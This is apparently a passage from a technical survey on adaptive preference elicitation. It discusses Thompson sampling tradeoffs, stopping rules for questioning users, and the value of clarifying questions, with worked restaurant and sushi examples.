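Some systems have both goals. A film service learns from films the user watches, and the exoskeleton wearer had to walk with every gait the system tried. In top-two Thompson sampling, β can balance the two goals. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) varied β from 0.1 to 0.99 and traced the tradeoff between an experiment's length and its total regret. When β is near 1, the system mostly repeats the option it currently rates highest, which is pleasant for the user but makes it slower to confirm that this option is the best.

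Comparisons can avoid much of this conflict if weak regret is the right measure. As *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) points out, a question then adds no regret when either item is the best one, so a system can put the item it currently rates best in every pair and keep testing other items against it.

### When to stop

Most experiments in earlier sections stop after a fixed number of questions. A fixed number is easy to explain to users, but it is too small for people with unusual tastes and too large for people whose favourite is obvious. Extra questions can even worsen the results, as they did for the full GUIDE system in the investment test.

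A confidence threshold adapts the number of questions to the person. Stopping when the favourite is, say, 90% likely to be the best can take many questions when two items are nearly tied, even though the choice between them hardly matters. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek instead stop when there is at most a 10% chance that the recommendation is more than 5% worse than the best item. Suppose the leader's estimated advantage over its only rival is 1%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The chance that the rival is better is then about 37%, but the chance that it is more than 5% better is only about 2%, so the system can stop.

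With several rivals, their method adds up these chances, which makes it cautious when many items are close. The calculation uses the posterior, so it remains valid even though earlier answers determined which questions came next. It needs a reasonable prior and noise level.

In their method, users say how many times better one item is than another. The system pairs the current leader with the highest-ranked item it hasn't yet been compared with, and re-ranks the items after each answer. In simulations with a cap of two extra comparisons per item, the stopping rule saved 11% to 36% of those comparisons. For 15 items the cap would be 30, so the rule would save between 3 and 11 questions. Among the runs the rule stopped, at most 9.5% had a loss above 5%, close to the intended 10%.

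Unlike either kind of threshold, the decision-theoretic rule accounts for the burden of a question, allowing another one only if the answer is worth more than the trouble. The value and the burden must be in the same units. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) gives the example of a document that costs £5 to read and is worth £200 if it is relevant. In a restaurant interview, utility can be the chance that the diner likes the place. A burden of 0.01 then means the diner would accept a one-percentage-point lower chance of liking the place to avoid one more question.

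In the three-restaurant example from earlier sections, when the system stops depends heavily on how it calculates the value of asking questions. If it knew all three utilities exactly, its recommendation would be worth 0.068 more on average. No plan can gain more than that, so if the burden of answering one question exceeds 0.068, the system should recommend A, its current favourite, immediately. But the one-step EVOI of every yes-or-no question is zero, so a system that relies on it stops immediately, however small that burden is.

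Asking about B twice, which gains 0.025, lies between these extremes. If the system asks the second question only after a yes to the first, it asks 1.67 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile when a question costs less than 0.015.

*APRICOT* (2024), a system that plans tasks to suit a person's preferences, stops asking questions once some plan has a low enough expected disadvantage. This is the average amount by which the plan falls short of the best plan for each possible set of preferences. For A it is the same 0.068. The rule stops when perfect information would be worth little, which avoids the mistake of looking only one question ahead, but it can keep asking when no available question would help.

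### When a question costs as much as a wrong guess

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study an assistant that produces something with n yes-or-no features, such as a travel plan. The assistant asks the user about k features and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is n − k − B, so each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess. Users belong to one of two groups that mostly want opposite things, but each user departs from their group's taste on any given feature with probability p.

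Take ten features and p = 0.1. The average utility for a fixed number of questions is:

| Questions | Groups of equal size | 90% in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 6.14 |

When the groups are equal in size, the assistant does best to ask one question, which usually reveals the person's group and reduces the expected number of wrong guesses from 5 to 1.62. When 90% of users are in one group, it does best to ask nothing and assume that everyone belongs to that group. People in the majority then get a utility of 9 and people in the minority get 1, a difference that the average doesn't show.

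Now suppose each question counts as only 0.3 of a wrong guess and the groups are equal. A second question saves only 0.18 wrong guesses, because the new answer either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A system that looks one step ahead therefore stops after one question, with a utility of 8.08. Asking three questions gives 8.24, since the third answer breaks ties. Asking two, and a third only if the first two disagree, gives 8.40. A good stopping rule helps partly by asking extra questions only of the people who need them.

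Park and colleagues tried the same cost of 0.3 on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. The assistant had to predict all ten preferences, which is harder than recommending one item. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As the researchers gave more weight to the users who did worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten, because stopping early mainly hurts people with uncommon tastes.
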